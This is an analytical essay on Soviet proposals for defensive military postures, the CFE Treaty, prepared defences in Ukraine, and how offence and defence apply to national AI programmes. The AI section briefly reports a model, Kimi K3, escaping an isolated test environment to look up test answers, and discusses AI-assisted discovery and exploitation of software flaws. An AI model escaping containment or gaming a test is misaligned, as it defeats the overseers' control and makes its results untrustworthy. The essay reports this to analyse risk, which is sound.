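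The next move, to forces that can expel an invader but not invade, is hard to verify. One government could secretly keep the ability to invade, but the other would still have strong reserves to resist an attack.

Giving up those reserves for a purely tactical defence is therefore the most dangerous change for one side to make alone. Both sides would have to make it at the same time, with inspectors already at work.

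Size complicates all of these moves. A large country needs some long-range mobility just to cover its own territory, which Møller notes almost inevitably gives it some ability to invade a small neighbour. Even if Russia and Estonia both adopted the most defensive posture available to them, Estonia would still be in danger. For such states Møller recommends alliances or collective security, in which several countries contribute parts of a joint force that none of them could use alone to attack.

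### The transition plans of 1988

In September 1988 American and Soviet specialists met in Moscow at IMEMO, the institute whose journal had published Kokoshin and Larionov. *Joint US-Soviet Seminar on Conventional Arms Reduction in Europe* describes two detailed plans they discussed and a third a Soviet official outlined later that week. All three would have moved both alliances in the same direction as the four variants, though none used the variants as its stages.

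| | Jonathan Dean | IMEMO | Soviet official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts | 50% of troops and offensive weapons | 50% of offensive arms in the inner zone, 30% in the middle, 15% in the outer | To about half of current forces, then until little or no offensive capability was left |
| Pace | Ten years, in steps of 10% | One phase | Three steps, without dates |
| Border zone | 50 km to the west, 100 km to the east | 100 km on each side | Not a separate first step |
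| Checks | 400–500 inspections a year per alliance at first, overflights and permanent observers | Data on units, down to battalions in the inner zone; monitored storage | No quota; officers at the meeting were open to overflights and permanent observers |

Dean had been the chief American negotiator at earlier, largely fruitless talks on force reductions. His plan covered tanks, artillery, armoured fighting vehicles, armed helicopters, combat aircraft and short-range missiles, with separate talks for the missiles. Both sides would first cut each kind of weapon to 10 per cent below the lower of the two sides' levels, and then by another 10 per cent every two years. If NATO had 100 of some weapon and the Warsaw Pact had 200, both would go down to 90 in the first step, with NATO giving up 10 and the Warsaw Pact 110.

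The real differences were larger still. A West German draft set the first target for tanks in Central Europe at 5 per cent below NATO's level. By NATO's estimates, the Warsaw Pact would have had to remove 25,000 tanks to meet this target, and NATO 800.

The cuts would begin in Central Europe and later extend from the Atlantic to the Urals. Whole battalions or larger units would be removed, so that inspectors could check that units were gone as well as count vehicles. Their equipment would be destroyed, stored under guard or passed to reserve units to replace older weapons. The two alliances would start by exchanging data on their forces down to battalion level, and would place observers at ports, border crossings, airfields and division headquarters. Even the lower figure of 400 inspections a year would mean more than one a day in each alliance.

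The IMEMO plan, which Nikolai Kishilov presented, divided the same territory into three nested zones. The inner zone consisted of West Germany, the Benelux countries and Denmark on one side and East Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary on the other. Both sides would reduce their combat-ready units there to 40 per cent below the number held by the side with fewer. The middle zone added France, Britain, six American reinforcement divisions and three Soviet border districts, and units would be cut by 25 per cent. The outer zone added the rest of European NATO, parts of the United States, Romania, Bulgaria and the other Soviet districts west of the Urals, with a cut of 10 per cent. The plan also included some naval aircraft, in which the West was stronger, but left out most limits on interceptors, in which the Soviet Union was stronger.

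The official, a military adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee, had a simpler scheme. The two sides would first remove their asymmetries and make some substantial cuts. They would then reduce what remained to about half of current levels, and finally keep cutting until neither had much ability to attack. Gorbachev had proposed something similar at a summit in Moscow a few months earlier. In his version, inspectors would help settle disagreements over data before the two sides removed their imbalances. The two sides would then cut about 500,000 troops, and restructure their forces for defence in a third stage.

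The worked example suggests that leaving restructuring until last is a mistake. If the official's second step cut all kinds of units equally, two armies with 10 mobile divisions each could still attack at 6:1 afterward, and their lines would be thinner. Dean told Congress that a more equal confrontation just below NATO's existing level could make both sides more nervous. Galvin disagreed. He thought an army needs the same abilities to defend as to attack, and he wanted rough parity quickly as a first step.

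Dean's plan did better on this point. As outlined in the Pugwash newsletter, it did not cap antitank, antiaircraft and light infantry forces, and it let soldiers from disbanded tank units join them. In the example, this is like turning 5 of the 10 mobile divisions into fixed ones, which lowers the ratio from 6:1 to 3:1. That would only just reach the limit after ten years of cuts, but the danger would decline at every step.

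*Stability and Arms Control in Europe* (Wachter and Krohn, 1989) reports on meetings where serving officers from three NATO and three Warsaw Pact countries raised a similar concern that, without restructuring, the forces left after cuts could still launch a surprise attack. The officers first proposed having fewer combat-ready troops and spreading them out, so that any preparation for an attack would require visible movements. The second step would be to close foreign bases and bring all troops home.

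Participants at the Moscow seminar disagreed about the width of the border zone. Dean wanted it twice as wide in the east because NATO had less room to retreat, but the Soviets were not ready to accept this. One of them observed that even a zone reaching 150 km to the east, which would have meant an almost complete Soviet withdrawal from East Germany, would give defenders only 24 more hours of warning. In the example, a day could be enough if three of the defender's ten mobile divisions could reach the right sector in that time. Many participants still valued the zone more for building trust than for preventing surprise. As an easier alternative, one Soviet participant suggested removing several tank battalions from each division near the border, along with bridges, fuel and spare parts.

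The two sides also feared different kinds of war. Several Soviets expected any war to be over within a few weeks, and IMEMO's computer models covered only the first two weeks. The Americans worried that the Warsaw Pact could mobilise faster over the first 50 days, so they wanted limits on reserve units as well. Nuclear weapons were a further obstacle. One Soviet analyst said that non-provocative defence was impossible unless they were removed, while the Americans replied that NATO would not remove more of them until the balance on the ground had improved. Sullivan's paper gives a reason for NATO's caution, arguing that deep nuclear cuts would make changing conventional posture riskier, above all during the transition.

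Some of the Americans also raised the problem of breakout. Tank factories inside the reduction zones would keep operating, and a government could send their output to new divisions at short notice. The participants considered requiring each side to report its production, store new weapons under guard near the factory and declare the destination of each major weapon. In the example, three extra mobile divisions are enough to upset the balance. The safeguards would work only if the other side could detect those divisions and strengthen its line before they were equipped and trained.

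## What Soviet and Russian policy adopted, and what later wars showed

The Soviet General Staff had begun working out how its troops would fight under a defensive doctrine before the specialists met in Moscow to compare plans for reductions. Its chief, Akhromeyev, explained the results to Polish staff officers on 14 April 1988, two months before the article on the four variants appeared. In *The Current State of Soviet Military Doctrine* (1988), he shared much of Kokoshin and Larionov's view of Kursk. He expected a war in Europe to usually begin with a strategic defensive operation, and thought a deliberate defence could bring considerable advantages, as it had in 1943. Soviet troops would spend half their training that year on defence.

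The layout he proposed also resembled Kursk. The main belt would be 20 to 25 km deep, and a second belt behind it would bring the tactical zone to 40 to 60 km. Armies would have further lines 70 to 80 km back, and fronts 150 to 250 km back. A division needed two days to prepare its belt and five or six to finish it, so he wanted commanders to do most of the work in peacetime. Much of this was still theory. Officers disagreed about who should hold which line, and nobody had assigned troops to the second belt.

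### Why the officers wanted a counteroffensive

Akhromeyev disagreed with the civilian reformers about what should follow the defence. He said that defence alone could not completely destroy the enemy, so Soviet forces had to begin decisive offensive operations after stopping the attack, or even during it. The English translation calls this a "counter-attack", but he meant a counteroffensive, which would need additional forces from the rear. The Red Army had taken half a year to turn the war around at Moscow in 1941, but he thought a modern army would have only a few weeks, so he wanted the counteroffensive to start early.

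The counteroffensive would "probably end" once the situation was stable and Soviet troops had reached the frontier, which sounds like the expulsion variant. But he also said that reaching the frontier should permit "further operations appropriate to the given situation", which would allow an invasion, as in the Kursk variant. He added that in a conventional war Soviet forces might have to attack the enemy's air force, headquarters and economy from the air. He left unclear whether the Polish army would have to stop at the border.

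The marshal saw no contradiction between a defensive doctrine and an offensive operation. In his view the doctrine was defensive because the Soviet Union would never start a war, but that did not determine how its troops would fight once one had begun. The distinction was older than Gorbachev's reforms, and Air & Space Forces Magazine traced it through Soviet textbooks. An officers' handbook of 1971 called Soviet doctrine offensive, a book from the Academy of Sciences changed the word to "defensive" in its 1981 edition, and a 1987 book for officers explained that only the political side of the doctrine was defensive. The magazine advised NATO's planners in March 1988 that none of this was really new. The advice was reasonable, because the tank armies had not moved. Kokoshin and Larionov had asked for a change in posture, but the Soviet Union had so far only stated its intentions.

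Other senior officers took similar positions but did not all favour the same variant. Defence Minister Yazov and General Vladimir Lobov, the first deputy chief of the General Staff, wanted a decisive blow that would throw the invader out, but did not insist on pursuing him until he was destroyed. The General Staff's academy went further, teaching officers to let an attacker penetrate, to counterattack, and then to launch a counteroffensive that could continue onto his territory, as members of the US Congress learned when they visited the Soviet Union in 1989. A smaller group of traditionalists would not rule out striking first. Very few officers supported a purely tactical defence.

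The officers also disputed the idea that an army's equipment shows whether it is defensive. They argued that a weapon is offensive or defensive depending on how a commander uses it. The American political scientist Snyder (1988) noted that the officers saw no need to restructure the Warsaw Pact's forces, and he suspected that the civilians cared more about announcing a new doctrine than carrying it out.

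Some Soviet officers also objected to making cuts first. Lobov told a Hungarian newspaper in August 1988 that one-sided cuts would worsen an imbalance that already favoured NATO. In October General Makhmut Gareyev, a deputy chief of the General Staff and its best-known theorist, pointed to NATO's superiority in strike aircraft and at sea. He thought it unfair to remove only the imbalances that favoured one side.

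The civilians replied by questioning the aim of destroying the enemy. Alexei Arbatov, a researcher at IMEMO, argued in April 1989 that nobody could win a nuclear war or a large conventional one, so the army's main task was to frustrate an attack through defensive operations. On this view, an aggressor who gains nothing has failed, even if most of his army survives. Sergei Karaganov, another civilian analyst, argued that the Soviet Union had built up its conventional forces, including its tanks, partly to make up for NATO's nuclear superiority, and that nuclear parity had removed the need. Vitaly Shlykov had gone furthest in a two-part article in the autumn of 1988, proposing that both sides give up all their tanks.

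The two camps were largely answering different questions, and neither settled how to deal with an attacker who has stopped but still holds a strip of the defender's land. Arbatov did not explain how to get the land back. The officers relied on a force to retake it but did not explain how an opponent could trust that force.

The officers' one great advantage was their control of most of the information. Major General Yuri Lebedev complained in the party's theoretical journal about the "inadequate training of political scientists in questions of military doctrine". But the General Staff withheld from Soviet researchers even figures that Western researchers already had. General Mikhail Moiseyev, who succeeded Akhromeyev, maintained in 1989 that only professional soldiers could give proper advice on such matters.

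### The cuts of December 1988

Gorbachev overruled the officers who opposed making cuts before NATO did. On 7 December 1988 he told the United Nations General Assembly that the Soviet Union would unilaterally cut its armed forces by 500,000 men within two years. Its forces in Eastern Europe and the European part of the Soviet Union would lose 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and Soviet forces in those countries would shrink by 50,000 men and 5,000 tanks.

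Two details of the cuts mattered more for the variants than the totals. Gorbachev also promised to withdraw the assault landing and river-crossing units from the three countries. An army needs such units to invade but can largely do without them in defence. A Soviet tank division had a little over 300 tanks, so the six divisions being withdrawn accounted for only about 2,000 of the 5,000 tanks to be removed, and the other 3,000 had to come from the divisions that stayed. Motorised infantry divisions in Eastern Europe were to lose about 40 per cent of their tanks and tank divisions more than 20 per cent, while both received more antitank and antiaircraft weapons. This changed the mix of forces as well as their size, whereas most of the transition plans discussed that September had left changing the mix until later.

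The Soviets could move first because they started with a large military lead. Andrei Kozyrev, a Foreign Ministry official who later became Russia's foreign minister, had argued in October that the balance of forces had "great reserves of stability", enough to allow major steps without waiting for the West. An alliance with twice as many tanks as its rival can scrap many of them without becoming vulnerable to attack.

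The General Staff was not ready for the reductions. It had supposedly been working on them since the summer, but it did not finish a withdrawal plan until May 1989. Details came out piecemeal, and East European governments sometimes contradicted them. Parts of the "disbanded" divisions turned up in divisions that stayed behind. Moiseyev announced that the army was eliminating 24 tank and motorised infantry divisions and the headquarters of four armies and four corps. Seven of those eight headquarters were in Asia, far from NATO. In July 1989 Gorbachev said that the army had also got rid of 101 "so-called divisions" and was no weaker as a result. These were probably skeleton units that existed mainly on paper.

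Gorbachev also changed the people in charge. Akhromeyev, who had opposed unilateral cuts, left the General Staff when Gorbachev announced them and became an adviser. The official reason was his health. Lobov moved to a lesser post in the Warsaw Pact command. In February 1989 Moiseyev admitted that military research bodies "often drag their feet" when asked to study defensive combat.

Exercises also changed, although less than the new doctrine suggested. By 1989 Warsaw Pact manoeuvres began with a defensive phase of about three weeks and then moved to a counteroffensive. Akhromeyev said publicly that Soviet forces would stay on the defensive for some 20 days while diplomats tried to end the war. This is the Kursk variant with a pause for negotiation. The pause was useful because it gave both governments time to stop before anyone crossed the border, but the plan still required forces for a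 counteroffensive.

Kokoshin and Larionov's articles deserve little of the credit for the cuts. They helped to supply a military argument for reductions that the country needed for other reasons. The budget deficit was growing, the shops were short of goods, and a negotiated treaty looked years away. In January 1989 Gorbachev announced that military spending would fall by 14.2 per cent, and weapons purchases by 19.5 per cent, by 1991.

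### The treaty of 1990

In November 1990 the 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, or CFE Treaty. It allowed each alliance to keep 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. No country could have more than about a third of the combined total. The Soviet Union, which had roughly 40,000 tanks in the area in 1988, could keep only about 13,000, while NATO had to give up far less.

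The treaty set equal limits for the two alliances, the parity that Boserup and others had warned about. But it capped the weapons most useful for a large attack and did not limit mines, antitank missiles or infantry, which moved both armies some way towards a more defensive mix. It also limited each alliance to 740 armoured bridge-laying vehicles in active units and set lower ceilings in zones around Central Europe. Inspectors could check compliance at short notice.

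Before the Soviet Union signed the treaty, its military moved more than 50,000 heavy weapons, including about 16,000 tanks, east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. It then claimed that some infantry divisions did not count because they belonged to the navy, and the dispute lasted until June 1991. Many of the tanks rusted in the open, and bringing them back would have taken a long time. Even so, the move illustrates the weakness of regional limits that Glantz described with the example of Manchuria.

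### Where Soviet forces stood in 1991

By 1991 the Soviet army was no longer positioned for an immediate counteroffensive, and a surprise attack on Western Europe was no longer practical. Soviet troops had left Hungary and Czechoslovakia by the end of June, the Warsaw Pact dissolved on 1 July, and the large force in eastern Germany was preparing to withdraw by 1994.

The Soviet army's equipment and plans put it somewhere between the Kursk variant and expulsion. The leadership preferred expulsion, and the loss of bridging and landing units fitted that choice. A purely tactical defence was never close to being policy. Hines and Mahoney, who studied Soviet concepts from 1987 to 1989, judged a defence partly by the role it gave to reserves and second-echelon troops, and by this test the army still looked like the one that fought at Kursk. It kept its tank divisions, though most had fewer tanks,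 and trained them for a counteroffensive, so a commander could have tried to cross a border with them.

The variants describe two alliances that adopt the same posture, but only NATO remained after the Warsaw Pact dissolved. NATO had declared in July 1990 that it would move away from forward defence and rely less on nuclear weapons. But it also wanted smaller, highly mobile forces, which are almost the opposite of troops who can fight only on their own ground. The danger of war in Central Europe declined because governments in Eastern Europe fell, before either side had finished rebuilding its army. The period therefore gives little evidence of whether any of the variants would have been stable.

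### Russian doctrine after 1991

The Gulf War of early 1991 made the case for prepared defence less convincing to Russian officers. Iraq had spent months building minefields, trenches and sand walls along Kuwait's border with Saudi Arabia. An American-led coalition bombed the Iraqi army for more than five weeks. The ground war began on 24 February and lasted four days. US Marines broke through both mine belts within hours, while the main armoured force drove round the open western end of the line.

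The 1991 Gulf War was the war of long-range weapons that Ogarkov had expected and Kokoshin had warned about in January 1988. It was not an entirely fair test of the 1987 argument, which assumed that the defender had antiaircraft weapons, capable reserves and no open flank. Iraq did not keep any of these advantages for long. But Russian military writers concluded that an army that waited for the enemy to strike first might not survive the strike, and some of them returned to the idea of acting first. The military doctrine of November 1993 dropped the Soviet promise not to use nuclear weapons first, because Russia's conventional forces were no longer strong enough to defend the country without them.

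Kokoshin was in the defence ministry while this happened, as first deputy minister and its most senior civilian from 1992 to 1997. He was then briefly secretary of Russia's Security Council in 1998. At the ministry he was mainly responsible for weapons development and the defence industry, at a time when the state bought hardly any new weapons. The minister until 1996, General Pavel Grachev, was a paratrooper who favoured mobile forces. Kokoshin published a history of Soviet strategic thought that again took Svechin's side, but he never had the authority to decide where Russian divisions were stationed or what they trained for.

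Russia continued to call its later military doctrines defensive. The 2014 doctrine committed Russia to using force only after exhausting peaceful means. In 2019 General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, described both a strategy of "active defence", which included acting early against threats, and limited operations beyond Russia's borders. By then Russian troops had fought in Georgia, seized Crimea and intervened in eastern Ukraine. Russia had kept the Soviet distinction between a defensive political doctrine and an offensive way of fighting.

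The history of the 1st Tank Army shows how posture changed. It helped stop the Germans in the south at Kursk in 1943. Later, as the 1st Guards Tank Army, it stood in East Germany, ready to advance west. It moved to Russia as Soviet forces withdrew, and Moscow disbanded it in the late 1990s. Russia formed it again near Moscow in 2014, and in February 2022 the army invaded north-eastern Ukraine. Russia suspended its participation in the CFE Treaty in 2007 and formally withdrew in November 2023.

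### The invasion of Ukraine

According to Military Strategy Magazine, Russia planned to take Kyiv in three days and conquer Ukraine within about six weeks. The planners expected little resistance, so they did not mobilise, built up few supplies and gave many units no warning. Russia attacked on a front of over 1,000 km with essentially one echelon of troops. Helicopters landed a force at Hostomel airport, near Kyiv, so that reinforcements could fly in. Ukrainian troops counterattacked and made the runway unusable, and an armoured column arrived too late. On 1 April the Russians were pulling back from around the capital.

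According to the magazine, Svechin, a Soviet theorist of the 1920s and 1930s, would have rejected such a gamble and, once it had failed, would have advised Russia to defend while it prepared for a long war. Kokoshin had brought Svechin back into the debate in 1988 to warn against this same faith in a quick offensive.

None of the four variants was in place when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, so the invasion does not show that any of them failed. Each assumes two sides with matching postures. Russia had strong mobile forces at the border, with bridging equipment and field hospitals, while Ukraine could not have mounted a serious invasion of Russia. No treaty limited the Russian force. Ukraine had used a military transparency agreement to ask Russia to explain its troop movements, but Russia had not answered. The nearest parallel is the unbalanced case, in which only one side keeps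 a large mobile force and the danger is a deliberate war of conquest.

However, the invasion exposes a gap in the theory of mutual defensive superiority. The Ukrainian defence around Kyiv was stronger than the Russian attack, but Russia attacked anyway because its leaders thought the defence was weaker. A strong defence can prevent a war only if the other side recognises its strength in advance. At Kursk the Red Army gained a great deal by hiding its reserves, and the Germans attacked a defence they had underestimated. A government that wants to avoid the battle has to give up some of that secrecy, even though this would help an enemy who attacked anyway.

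Warning was not enough either. Satellites had shown the build-up for months, and the United States had said openly that an invasion was coming. Ukraine dispersed its aircraft and air defences shortly beforehand but did not order general mobilisation until the day of the attack, partly because it feared causing panic and damaging the economy.

### Prepared defences in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has tested the 1987 claim about prepared defence more thoroughly than any other war since 1945. Ukraine had been fortifying its line in the Donbas since 2014, and the Russians made little progress around Avdiivka for many months. In the south, few Ukrainian troops guarded the exits from Crimea, and Russian columns reached Kherson and Melitopol, over 100 km away, within about a week. The same army attacked in both places, although it had more room to manoeuvre in the south.

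The Ukrainian breakthrough in September 2022 followed the same pattern with the roles reversed. Russia had moved many of its better units from the Kharkiv region to Kherson, leaving a thin line of weaker troops without deep defences behind it. The Ukrainians broke through near Balakliia and reached Kupiansk, a railway junction about 70 km away, in roughly five days. At Kherson, where the Russians were stronger and better dug in, the Ukrainians advanced slowly and took heavy losses. The Russians withdrew in November because Ukrainian rockets had wrecked the bridges that carried their ammunition and other supplies.

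After these defeats, Russia built the largest defensive system in Europe since the Second World War. In the Zaporizhzhia region, where it expected the next attack, it built up to three lines in a zone up to 30 km deep. The lines combined trenches, antitank ditches and rows of concrete obstacles. Soviet-style regulations called for minefields about 120 m deep, but Russian engineers extended many to 500 m and used rockets to lay more mines behind Ukrainian vehicles that had already crossed.

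Ukraine attacked in early June 2023 with newly formed brigades and Western tanks, hoping to reach Melitopol and cut the land route to Crimea. The first columns stopped in the minefields, where artillery and helicopters with antitank missiles hit them. American and European officials estimated that up to a fifth of the equipment Ukraine sent into battle in the first two weeks was damaged or destroyed. The Ukrainians then switched to small groups of infantry, which reduced vehicle losses but slowed the advance. They took the village of Robotyne at the end of August and reached part of the main Russian line beyond it, but got no further.

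| | Time to prepare | Depth of the defences | Attacker's advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kursk, north, 1943 | Almost 3 months | 250–300 km | 12 km in a week |
| Kursk, south, 1943 | Almost 3 months | 250–300 km | 35 km in just over a week |
| Kharkiv region, 2022 | Several months, little used | Shallow | About 70 km in 5 days |
| Zaporizhzhia region, 2023 | About 7 months | Up to 30 km | About 10 km in 4 months |

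In one respect the 2023 battle supports Kokoshin and Larionov better than Kursk does. The Soviets had a large advantage in men in 1943, so Kursk did not show whether a prepared defence could hold without one. The Russians in the south probably had no advantage on that scale, yet they held and lost less ground than the Soviets had, despite much shallower defences.

Ukraine also had very little air cover, its new brigades had only months of training, and it divided its forces between three directions. The Russians did not rely on their defensive belts alone. They counterattacked constantly to regain lost positions, and in August they moved an elite airborne division to Robotyne from another part of the front. As at Kursk, mines and guns slowed the attack, and mobile reserves helped to stop it. An army limited to tactical defence would have had fewer mobile reserves to send.

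Prepared defences also fail slowly. Avdiivka fell in February 2024 after a four-month assault in which Russia suffered very heavy losses. By then, Russian aircraft had begun to break up strong points with large glide bombs. Russia took about 4,000 square kilometres in 2024, less than 1 per cent of Ukraine. This fits the claim that a prepared defence can prevent a breakthrough, but it is less reassuring for a country that cannot accept losing a village at a time for years. Ukraine's entry into the Kursk region that August, across a weakly guarded border, confirmed that both armies could still move fast where the other had not prepared defences.

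### Drones and the strength of defence

Small drones have strengthened the defence in Ukraine mainly by making it hard to gather troops for an attack. In the example of the two armies of thirty divisions, the attacker wins by secretly bringing all his mobile divisions to one sector. By 2025 drones watched the front almost continuously, and either side could hit vehicles 10 km or more behind it. A commander who assembled even a company of tanks risked losing it before it reached the enemy's trenches.

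Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research body, estimated in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. They also found that between 60 and 80 per cent of Ukraine's explosive-carrying drones failed to reach their targets, and that drones worked best together with artillery. Drones therefore added to the older combination of mines, guns and obstacles more than they replaced it. In June 2025 Seth Jones and Riley McCabe of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington calculated that Russian troops in the Kharkiv region had advanced an average of 50 m a day, slower than the British and French on the Somme in 1916.

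Drones can also favour the attacker. In the autumn of 2020 Azerbaijan used them against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh, who had fortified their lines over more than two decades. The Armenians lacked the antiaircraft defence that Kokoshin and Larionov considered as necessary as antitank guns, so they had few means of shooting the drones down. The drones destroyed Armenian artillery, air defences and reserves, Azerbaijani ground troops broke through on the flat southern part of the front, and the war ended after 44 days.

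Attackers also adapted in the war in Ukraine. Early in 2025 Russian drones guided by fibre-optic cable, which the Ukrainians could not jam, attacked the road that supplied Ukrainian troops in Sudzha and helped to force them out. Drones also allowed Ukraine to hold its front with very few infantry, sometimes a handful of men to several hundred metres, but this left gaps that soldiers could get through on foot even where the defences were deadly to tanks. In August 2025 small groups of Russian infantry did so near Dobropillia and got more than 10 km behind the line before Ukrainian reserves contained them.

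The more awkward problem for the variants is that drones are hard to classify as offensive or defensive. An inspector can learn something about whether an army could invade by counting its tanks and bridging vehicles, but much less by counting its small drones, because the same models can protect a trench or support an assault on one. Drones can also strike distant targets without an invasion. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 small, cheap drones from trucks that it had smuggled into Russia, and damaged or destroyed strategic bombers at several air bases, one of them in Siberia. Limits on tanks, troops or river-crossing equipment would not have covered those drones.

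## What counts as offensive in a national AI programme

Advanced AI is even harder to classify as offensive or defensive than small drones are. A national AI programme consists of the chips, data centres, laboratories, staff and state bodies through which a country develops and uses AI, and much of it does civilian work. Before two rivals could arrange such programmes defensively, as Kokoshin and Larionov proposed for armies, they would have to agree on which parts of each programme threaten the other country, and that depends on what the other country fears.

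### Four fears

One fear is that a country could suddenly gain a decisive lead. If its AI could greatly speed up AI research itself, a rival a few months behind might soon be years behind. The leader could then read the rival's secret communications or find a way to disable its nuclear forces, and might get what it wanted without attacking anyone. Nobody knows whether a lead would have such effects or last long enough to matter. Publicly available models have similar abilities. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot's new model came within a point of the American model Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test. But laboratories also have unreleased models, so outsiders cannot easily measure the real gap.

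The fear of attack is closest to the one Kokoshin and Larionov dealt with. On the battlefield, AI mostly improves weapons that an inspector can already see, such as drones and missiles. Attacks on computer networks are the harder case, and one example comes from October 2026. PHP is a programming language behind nearly 70 per cent of websites. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) describes two flaws in it that let a stranger take control of a server without a password. Its maintainers published fixes on 21 October. Within days, hackers had used the flaws to break into 24 firewalls, the devices that guard the entrance to an organisation's network. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reports that two of the firewalls appeared to belong to an environment affiliated with the US government. The security company Dream, which found the campaign,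 attributed it to a Chinese actor, partly because of traces of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. The hackers had also installed Claude Code, an American tool.

A state may also fear sabotage of its own programme. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant around 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. A saboteur could damage a data centre's cooling, corrupt the data for a training run, or delete a finished model. The further one side pulls ahead, the more reason the other has to try this, and some analysts want states to use the threat of sabotage as a deterrent.

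A government that means no harm may still lose control of an AI model. Constantin mentions that Kimi K3, the predecessor of Moonshot's new model, escaped from an isolated test environment to look up the test answers online. The Kursk model does not account for such accidents, because tank divisions move only when ordered to. If an escaped AI model damaged another country's networks, that country could easily mistake the accident for an attack.

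### How far the parts of the Kursk defence carry over

At Kursk the main threat was the tank, which inspectors can count and which has few civilian uses. The closest thing in an AI programme is a capable model together with the chips to run it. Inspectors could count the chips, but this would show them a programme's size and not its purpose, since the same chips can run a hacking agent or a weather forecast. Models are also easy to copy, so a state could claim to have deleted one and keep it on a few hidden disks, whereas a disbanded tank division would take a long time to rebuild. Jonathan Dean's plan of 1988 capped tanks and left antitank weapons alone, but a cap on models that can hack would also remove the tools that find flaws so that they can be repaired.

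Repaired software and strict control over who can log in are much better counterparts to fortifications. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists control of the digital terrain among the defender's advantages, and the Red Army had the same advantage when it chose where to dig. But most organisations build on the same software, so a single flaw in PHP exposed servers all over the world, as if every strong point along a front had the same hidden gap. Repairs to shared software can spread just as widely.

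Digital defenders also have less need for secrecy. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) recounts the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that publishing a program's code helps defenders more than hackers, since flaws are hard to keep secret and outsiders can help fix them. An army that published the location of its mines, by contrast, would learn little in return. A state could therefore let a rival see much of its digital defence without losing much. This would ease the problem Ukraine had in 2022, when Russia attacked because it had not recognised how strong Ukraine's defence was.

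Kursk's defence in depth applies partly to computer networks. The hackers in October could run commands on a firewall through the PHP flaws, but they needed another flaw, in the Linux operating system, to take full control. Each extra step gives the defender another chance to catch the intruder, as *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out. At Kursk, however, depth worked by delaying the attacker until the reserves arrived. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns of automated attacks that take minutes instead of weeks and succeed before any human can respond. Layers of defence will not help much against such attacks unless software monitors the layers and can respond by itself.

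For cyberattacks, the comparison with Kursk is weakest on warning time. The Red Army had almost three months to prepare in 1943, and satellite images showed the Russian army gathering for months before February 2022. Preparations for a cyberattack don't appear in satellite images. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the PHP flaws to 17 October, four days before the patches came out. Most of the attacks on the firewalls took place on 23 and 24 October, two or three days after the patches. A country therefore has to keep its network defences in place all the time instead of waiting for signs of an attack. A sudden lead in AI might come with more warning, because it would probably require large data centres, which take a long time to build.

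The third of the 1988 variants depends on an army stopping at the border, a limit with no counterpart in hacking because the hackers never had to cross a border. They found about 19,000 firewalls on the internet, filtered them by software version and country, and ended up with 240 targets in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Governments could instead agree to spare certain kinds of target, such as hospitals and nuclear command systems. But such a rule would limit only what governments did, so an opponent would have to trust them to follow it, whereas Kokoshin and Larionov wanted to limit what forces were able to do. A breach would also be hard to recognise. In 22 of the 24 firewalls, the hackers only left themselves a way to get back in, which would be equally useful for spying and sabotage.

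The closest equivalent to military reserves is spare computing power and the staff to use it. Like the Soviet tank armies, these can serve either defence or attack. A country can use a data centre to search for flaws in its own software or a rival's, and can switch between the two much faster than the 5th Guards Tank Army could reach Prokhorovka. Backup copies and spare equipment are safer reserves because they help an organisation recover from an attack but are of little use for launching one.

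### One model for attack and defence

The hardest problem for the comparison is that the same general model can be used for both attack and defence. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found flaws in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. Repairs began only after a team at the company Calif, working with AI, developed successful attacks in 2026. OpenAI, whose model had helped, wrote that the same capabilities could help attackers develop exploits quickly.

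The work was defensive because of how the team used it. They reported the flaws to the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and the biggest hosting companies got the fixes before the public did. Whittaker thinks this probably prevented a wave of break-ins. But someone else had a working attack before the fixes came out, either by stealing the details or by finding the flaws independently. Dream believes the hackers who attacked the firewalls had also developed their own version.

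A few months earlier, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK, a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK's designers meant it to resist future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the model's attack, which halved HAWK's effective key size. The model worked with one researcher, who was not an expert in that kind of cryptography, and the attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 to develop. It cut the expected number of steps needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break. Doubling the key size would restore the intended security but remove much of HAWK's appeal. Anthropic told the designers in June and published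 the attack on 28 July.

Nobody was using HAWK yet, and the review was meant to find such weaknesses, so finding the attack was a success for defence. If Anthropic had kept the attack secret and HAWK had become a standard, the same 60 hours of work would have given the company a hidden advantage over everyone who relied on HAWK. Anthropic also showed its results to the US government and industry partners before publication. To Americans this was responsible behaviour, but a Chinese official could reasonably have wondered what else the US government sees early and whether all of it is published afterwards.

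Moonshot tried to make the model itself less offensive. It planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the numbers that make up the model, and nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. It therefore removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the results were as follows:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
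| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

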